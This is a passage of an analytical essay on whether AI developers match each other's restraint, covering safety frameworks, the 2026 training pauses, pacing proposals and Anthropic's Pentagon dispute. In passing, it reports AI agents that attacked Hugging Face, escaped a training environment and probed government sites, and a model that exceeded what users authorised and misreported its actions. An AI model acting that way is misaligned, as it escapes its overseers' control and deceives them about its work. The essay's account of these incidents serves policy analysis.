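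Anthropic's promise was unilateral, because it applied regardless of what other companies did. The company would not have to slow down as long as its safeguards kept pace with its models' capabilities. It could loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

### How other companies copied the policy

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

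Anthropic published its safety policy first, but the other companies had other reasons to follow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been promoting such policies independently. The British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one is no longer much evidence of a company's intentions. The other companies would probably have written policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and in a different form.

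The frameworks look alike. Each company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and lists the safeguards it will need if a model has them. The companies differ more on what they will do if a competitor is less careful.

| Framework | When the company holds back | If a competitor is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pauses training or delays release if safeguards fall behind | No exception for ordinary competition |
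| OpenAI, December 2023 | Does not release a model that is still above "medium" risk with safeguards, or develop one further that is above "high" | No exception |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | As in 2023 | May lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Releases a dangerous model only once it judges the safeguards adequate | May not adopt the framework's measures unless others adopt similar ones |
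| Meta, February 2025 | Withholds "high" risk models and stops developing "critical" ones | No explicit exception, but a model is "critical" only if it uniquely enables a catastrophic attack |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Needs safeguards before releasing a "high" capability model, and during development of a "critical" one | May adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
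| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delays if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Need not delay once it has lost its lead |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. Before relaxing its rules, it would confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In its 2024 exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's exception is the broadest because it doesn't require a particular trigger.

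### What the exceptions do to the promise

These clauses resemble tit for tat, since each company promises to be careful as long as the others are. But in Axelrod's tournaments, tit for tat punished a defector by lowering its score. An AI company that drops its safeguards does little harm to the careless competitor in particular and adds to a danger everyone shares, so the threat is unlikely to deter anyone.

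The clauses also mean that a single developer with no framework could release a dangerous model and give several more careful companies grounds to relax their rules at the same time. Meta's definition of critical risk can have a similar effect, even though it doesn't mention competitors, because a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once somebody else has released one that can do the same.

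There is still a reasonable case for including exit clauses in promises of restraint. A company that expects a rival to exploit its restraint may refuse to make any promise without one, and publishing the conditions for exit is more honest than quietly breaking the promise. Withholding a dangerous model also protects people less if another is already available to everyone.

Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it made delay depend on its lead over competitors. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the revised policy, Anthropic delays until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Since Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months at most, the policy could rarely require a longer delay than that. Anthropic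 also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

Competitors copied the form of Anthropic's policy, but its binding part weakened, first through exceptions and then at Anthropic itself, which had invented it. No competitor exploited the original promise, because Anthropic had not paused under it. Anthropic weakened the promise because it expected to fall behind if it ever had to pause.

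The copying still had two useful results, though neither required anyone to stop training. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make biological and other weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent. Both companies accepted the expense of the safeguards and still sold their models. California also used voluntary frameworks as a starting point for regulation, as their defenders had hoped.

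### The pauses of summer 2026

Companies stopped training in 2026 after their own agents misbehaved. OpenAI halted training in July after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both the attack and early tests suggesting that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

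The framework existed for cases like this, and OpenAI did respond. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power OpenAI needed. A company that revises its rules as a model approaches their limit may be learning from new evidence or loosening them to accommodate the model, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within a few weeks.

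Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Two rivals had therefore held back in the same summer, but not in response to each other, since each was dealing with a fault in its own systems and would have had to pause whatever the other did.

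By 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by training more slowly, because it can use the chips to serve its paying customers.

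### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

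Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access to its staff, models and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic would give the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and let them publish what they found. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Even if the evaluators could see and verify everything, the commitment did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

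The second step faces a legal obstacle that governments did not face in the older arms control cases. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let the companies discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union could not easily do the same, since it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. A company that wants to slow down without breaking competition law may therefore have to do so alone and hope that others follow.

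### The replies

Altman answered within about a day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. This is the clearest match in the episode, because Altman promptly promised the same measure and credited Amodei with it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) also reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have a cost.

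OpenAI might have slowed down even without Amodei's essay. It had used the word "pacing" for its own policy in August, and Altman said the subject had dominated internal discussion for weeks. The essay more likely influenced the promise to admit evaluators.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". That committed xAI to nothing.

After meeting Xi Jinping in late September, President Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Companies could expect little help from him in setting a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

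### The White House Accord

The five main American developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If so, it extended part of his first step to companies whose leaders had sent him a three-word reply or none at all.

Two months later, on 3 December, the White House said that the six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

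Hiring an auditor who visits to check a company's procedures would only partly match Anthropic's commitment, because the auditor may see much less than an evaluator with a badge and a laptop. The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, but all the signatories face the same dates, and none has to wonder whether the others will follow. A company that meets those dates is keeping an agreement brokered by the government, which is weak evidence that it would have followed Anthropic's example without the agreement.

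### Anthropic's measures in November

Anthropic had earlier wanted any pause to be joint and verified, but on 30 November it announced several smaller steps of its own. In addition to the six-week delay in pretraining, it will pause general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It will also observe an experimental 14-day wait before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

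The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It said it would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Unlike the summer pauses, these steps did not follow a particular incident.

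One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice, and asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and now needed its chips for the later stages of training them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The transfer of staff is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that meant to use the six weeks to get ahead would want to keep those people in their existing roles.

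Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it said it had paused general releases. The pause is open to a complaint like Reagan's about the Soviet test halt, because a company can more easily stop launching models just after it has launched its best one. As with Gorbachev's halt, the pause will be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic keeps it up once competitors have overtaken those models.

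Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a heavy loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, and the price may have risen for other reasons. But if announcing restraint raises a company's value, an insincere company could gain by announcing it too, so the announcement reveals little about a company's intentions.

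### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. For a company three months ahead, it would be about half the lead. That measures what Anthropic might lose to a competitor, but it is a poor guide to how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the second quantity with a model of AI progress. Their figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

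| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

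The six-week delay amounts to only a few days overall because it affects one stage of one Anthropic model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods and continue training their existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. In these estimates, it delays the automation of AI research by roughly the length of one wait. It delays the later milestone by more, presumably because slower research at one stage leaves weaker tools for the next.

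Anthropic's wait could have a smaller effect in practice. The company has adopted it as an experiment and could drop it. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so its effect depends heavily on which models Anthropic counts as frontier advances. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI or Google does not, that competitor could reach the same capability on its original schedule.

Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait would add less than a tenth of a year. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included a six-week halt in all progress would still bring as much improvement as about 21 months at the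 old speed.

### What the competitors did in the same months

OpenAI both slowed down and kept selling new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, records that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and released two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month, after Altman had endorsed pacing. Days later it paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. Condon reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites.

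OpenAI later gave a different reason for the September pause, saying that an agent had escaped from a closed training environment. It said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On either account, OpenAI was reacting to its own agents rather than to Anthropic. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol.

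Google sped up its releases. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Meta announced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October.

Google and Meta's conduct so far looks more like indifference than exploitation. Companies spend months preparing a model, so the two must have begun work on most of these models before Amodei's September essay, and would very likely have released them anyway. A competitor that wanted to exploit Anthropic's delay would start a large training run, or bring one forward, while Anthropic was waiting, and outsiders would learn of it only months later, if at all.

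A company can also gain from another's pause without planning to. While Anthropic holds back new models from general release, its customers can buy newer ones elsewhere. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon, used as a coding agent, did about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task. Any customers who switch for that reason would probably have been tempted even without the pause, but during it Anthropic can't try to win them back by making a new model generally available.

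One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay had slowed Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have risked less in November than it would have if OpenAI, its closest American rival, had not already lost time. Anthropic might even have been matching OpenAI, although Amodei gave no sign of this and described the delay as a higher standard the company had set for itself.

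### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests described in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other measured whether it honestly reported what it had done.

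The order of events suggests a match. Altman had endorsed pacing two weeks earlier, and shelving a finished model, unlike endorsing an essay, gives up revenue. OpenAI's executives may also have judged the test results more strictly because the whole industry was discussing restraint. The decision became public a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when looking responsible was particularly useful.

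The stated reasons, however, concern this model's faults, and a business customer would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI had already halted training twice over similar problems. It kept its earlier GPT-6 models on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an improved model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks.

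OpenAI probably decided independently, though records showing that it raised its pass mark after 12 September would be good evidence against this. This matters because a company that withholds a model only when its own tests go badly will not slow down because a competitor does, even if the two often pause at the same time.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap Astra 6.1, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same company could decide differently next time, and nobody outside it would have the power to stop it.

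### OpenAI's counterproposal

OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay the day it appeared. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

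One suggestion is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Schelling thought tacit bargaining needed a visible line, and a shared number could give competitors one. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Until companies settle those points, they can all endorse the proposal without changing their plans.

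OpenAI also argued for shared rules so that careful companies would not be left behind. Its position is similar to Anthropic's before November, when Anthropic was willing to slow down if others did. In the autumn, Altman had described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to pace AI, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

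### The race to the top and its critics

In response to this difficulty, Amodei argues that companies can influence each other without agreeing on anything. In his second essay, he describes three ways this "race to the top" works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. They also match practices that attract talented staff, customers or favourable press coverage. And the public can supervise the industry better if it has detailed analyses of the risks. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised and often implicit.

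The record since 2023 partly supports him. Competitors published frameworks, strengthened their safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, promised to let in outside evaluators. A company can do all of this while continuing to train and sell models. The mechanism he describes has not yet made a competitor delay a training run. A plausible reason is that competition for staff can also push a company to go faster. Recruits may prefer a company with outside evaluators, but a company that falls behind in capability may lose recruits as well as customers.

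Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because a company that leads has more influence on its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies it, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect on recruitment is real but considers the bargain a poor one, because Anthropic encourages others to race by racing for the lead itself. He also believes the safety standard it spreads is far too low for superintelligence, so competitors who match it have gained speed without becoming safe enough. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can influence others from second place, which weakens the argument for leading. Mowshowitz also worries that job applicants may praise a practice mainly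 to show that they would fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

It is hard to establish whether Anthropic accelerates its competitors, because OpenAI and Google would be racing each other without it. The criticism that it does becomes stronger as Anthropic moves ahead, because competitors then have a lead to close as well as a safety practice to copy. A cautious company in third place gives them little reason to hurry.

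Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and supports mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but he disagrees about how much slowing down is needed. He thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei proposes blocking models that reach a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, whereas Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Blocking a model requires a contested judgment about how dangerous it is, and companies and governments do not yet have reliable ways to make that judgment.

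## Limits on military uses of AI: a refused contract and a matched pledge

A company can also hold back by selling a model but refusing particular uses of it. In 2026 Anthropic lost its business with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) because it would not drop two such limits. Competitors took over the work, some with limits of their own. The United States, Britain and France have made a narrower promise about military AI, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China has joined them in part of it.

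### What each side demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department accepted these terms in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

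That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different justification for each limit. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle. A promise to obey the law would not prevent it, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The limit on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, was closer to a delay than a renunciation.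 His main objection was that current models are too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also said the department had not taken up an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He also offered to help move the department's work to another supplier.

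### What the government did

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation applied only to Claude's use in defence contracts.

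These measures threatened much more of Anthropic's business than the contract whose terms it had refused. The company told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that accepts such a risk is unlikely to be bluffing, so the refusal was a far more costly signal than Anthropic's earlier promises about training. But the risk also gave competitors a reason not to copy the refusal.

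Officials did not always act as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos.

### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

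On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" but does not give each company's terms. A press report gave some of Google's terms, but Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

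| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Should not be used for domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Must not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
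| Company's means of enforcement | The contract alone | Its own filters, cloud-only access and staff with security clearance | No veto, and must adjust its filters at the government's request |

OpenAI's weapons clause restricts the government less than the company's red line suggests, because it applies only where existing rules already require human control. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites calls for testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it was signed, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. A model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected to it, so the filters and the staff matter too.

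The surveillance clause became stricter after OpenAI signed. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberate tracking, including tracking that uses personal data bought from companies. The ban addressed the gap that Amodei had described four days earlier, but it does not cover surveillance that the government can call unintentional.

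OpenAI may also be better able to enforce its limits. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. OpenAI says it can check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If the report about Google is accurate, the company's limits are little more than a statement of intent.

### Substitution between suppliers

When a buyer can turn to another supplier, one supplier's refusal affects who provides a capability more than whether the buyer uses it. Economists call this substitution. Suppose four other companies could do the work and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that all four refuse and a 59 percent chance that the buyer finds a supplier. With eight companies, the buyer's chance rises to 83 percent.

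A refusal has more effect when few companies can do the work or when their decisions are linked, for instance because their employees share the same objections. It has less effect when the buyer can download a capable model and run it without anyone's permission.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic fairly quickly. On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven, a military data system, liked the newer ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

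Michael had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. Even by his account, it took about seven months, so Anthropic's refusal caused some delay and expense. But the refusal was unlikely to deny the military a capable model for long, because several American companies were only months apart in capability.

### Whether competitors exploited the refusal or matched it

Anthropic's rivals partly matched its restraint and partly exploited it. OpenAI had stayed out of classified work because it thought its safeguards were not ready, but it signed a contract for it on the day the government expelled Anthropic. Whatever its motive, this was open exploitation, because OpenAI gained revenue and influence that Anthropic's restraint had left available. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute. It also opposed the supply chain label and asked the department to offer every AI company the same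 terms.

Competitors would probably have won some of this work anyway. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wanted several suppliers regardless of the dispute. It is also unclear whether anyone supplied what Anthropic had refused to. The published terms discourage mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and no public evidence shows that a competitor's model has been used for either. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of such uses on classified networks.

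The best evidence of matching is OpenAI's contract amendment of 2 March, which tightened the terms on the point Amodei had publicly objected to days earlier. OpenAI's other red lines are weaker evidence, since it says several companies already shared them. Google also had some limits of its own. It signed the classified deal but, according to Tom's Hardware, withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, which suggests that both companies faced pressure from within. Competitors copied part of Anthropic's wording, but despite this pressure, neither OpenAI nor Google was willing to lose a contract by refusing the "lawful use" terms.

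### The government's case against a supplier's limits

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Congress can pass laws against surveillance or autonomous weapons, and voters can remove a president who abuses either, but they have no such control over Anthropic. If an AI model becomes essential to military operations, a company that decides which lawful operations can use the model has power that nobody gave it.

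Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

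This argument is strongest when there is only one supplier, as there was on the classified networks before the dispute. A commander with three other models available is much less exposed to one company's refusal. The argument also supports switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon do, better than it supports making contractors cut ties with the company. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz writes that the department's "all lawful use" wording was itself highly unusual. Relying on the law also does not answer Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has not caught up with AI.

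Two courts have reached opposite results on designations made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government was free to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and had not disputed that Anthropic was unable to alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

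On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the department had acted over a contract term, not the company's views. The majority also held that weighing the risks was a matter for the president and the defence secretary. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority opinion describes a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is installed, but it trains the next one. Lin had answered that the department tests each new model before using it.

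At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have more reason to avoid limits that the Pentagon dislikes.

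### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed governments have found it easier to agree on a limit for AI. In a joint paper submitted to a 2022 conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not require other countries to do the same. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar statement.

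China did so that November, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge, which also covers actions that inform the decision and so includes at least some warning and intelligence systems. Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse a document from a summit in Seoul that repeated the broader wording, although it may have objected to other parts of the document.

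Both governments had reasons of their own to want this limit. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated launch system could have responded by starting a nuclear war, so a government that automates the decision endangers its own country whatever its rival does. Leaders also have little wish to give a machine their most important power.

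The pledge required both countries to give up very little. Neither is known to have planned to let a computer order a nuclear launch, and China has traditionally kept its nuclear forces under tight central control. The pledges also allow AI to help analyse warnings, plan attacks and advise commanders. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decisions but must never make them. China matched the American statement but would probably have kept humans in control without it, so by the counterfactual test its conduct looks more like indifference than reciprocity.

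Substitution weakened Anthropic's limit, but it does not weaken this one, because no other country can make the American president's decision for the Pentagon. A rival that automated its own launches would gain an advantage only if it badly feared losing the chance to retaliate.

Russia has more reason for that fear than most, because its planners have long worried about an attack that kills the leadership before it can order a response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation after such an attack. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but chose one that left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. The officers could launch only if leaders had given permission in advance, contact with those leaders had been lost and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.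 A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system still existed.

Russia has not joined the pledge. Under its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but the doctrine does not commit Russia to keeping AI out of that decision. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted human control in principle but insisted that each country decide what form that control takes.

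None of the four governments appears to have withdrawn its statement by December 2026, although the Lima statement was not a treaty and Biden left office two months after making it. Congress strengthened the American position in December 2024 with a law making it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But in 2025 both the United States and Russia voted against a United Nations resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. A government can oppose such a resolution and still keep humans in control, so the vote mainly shows that neither country wanted the General Assembly to set the rules.

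No one verifies any of these pledges. To check them, inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of nuclear command systems, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems. A tour of a command bunker would prove little, since the government could change the software afterwards. Even a government that kept its word could give an officer only two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation, and no outsider would know how much control that officer had.

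## Would China match an American slowdown?

China gave up almost nothing when it agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Slowing AI would be a much larger sacrifice, since both governments expect the technology to make their countries richer and stronger. The United States has never slowed AI development as a national policy, so there is no Chinese response to study. Anyone predicting one has to infer it from official statements and how much Chinese companies rely on American models and chips.

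### The case that China would take advantage

On 8 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI.

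The American lead is narrow enough to make this a serious worry. Amodei says Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford University index that puts the performance gap at only 2.7 percent. If the lead is six months, a halt of a year or two could let Chinese companies overtake American ones, but a six-week delay like Anthropic's could not. Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a short one.

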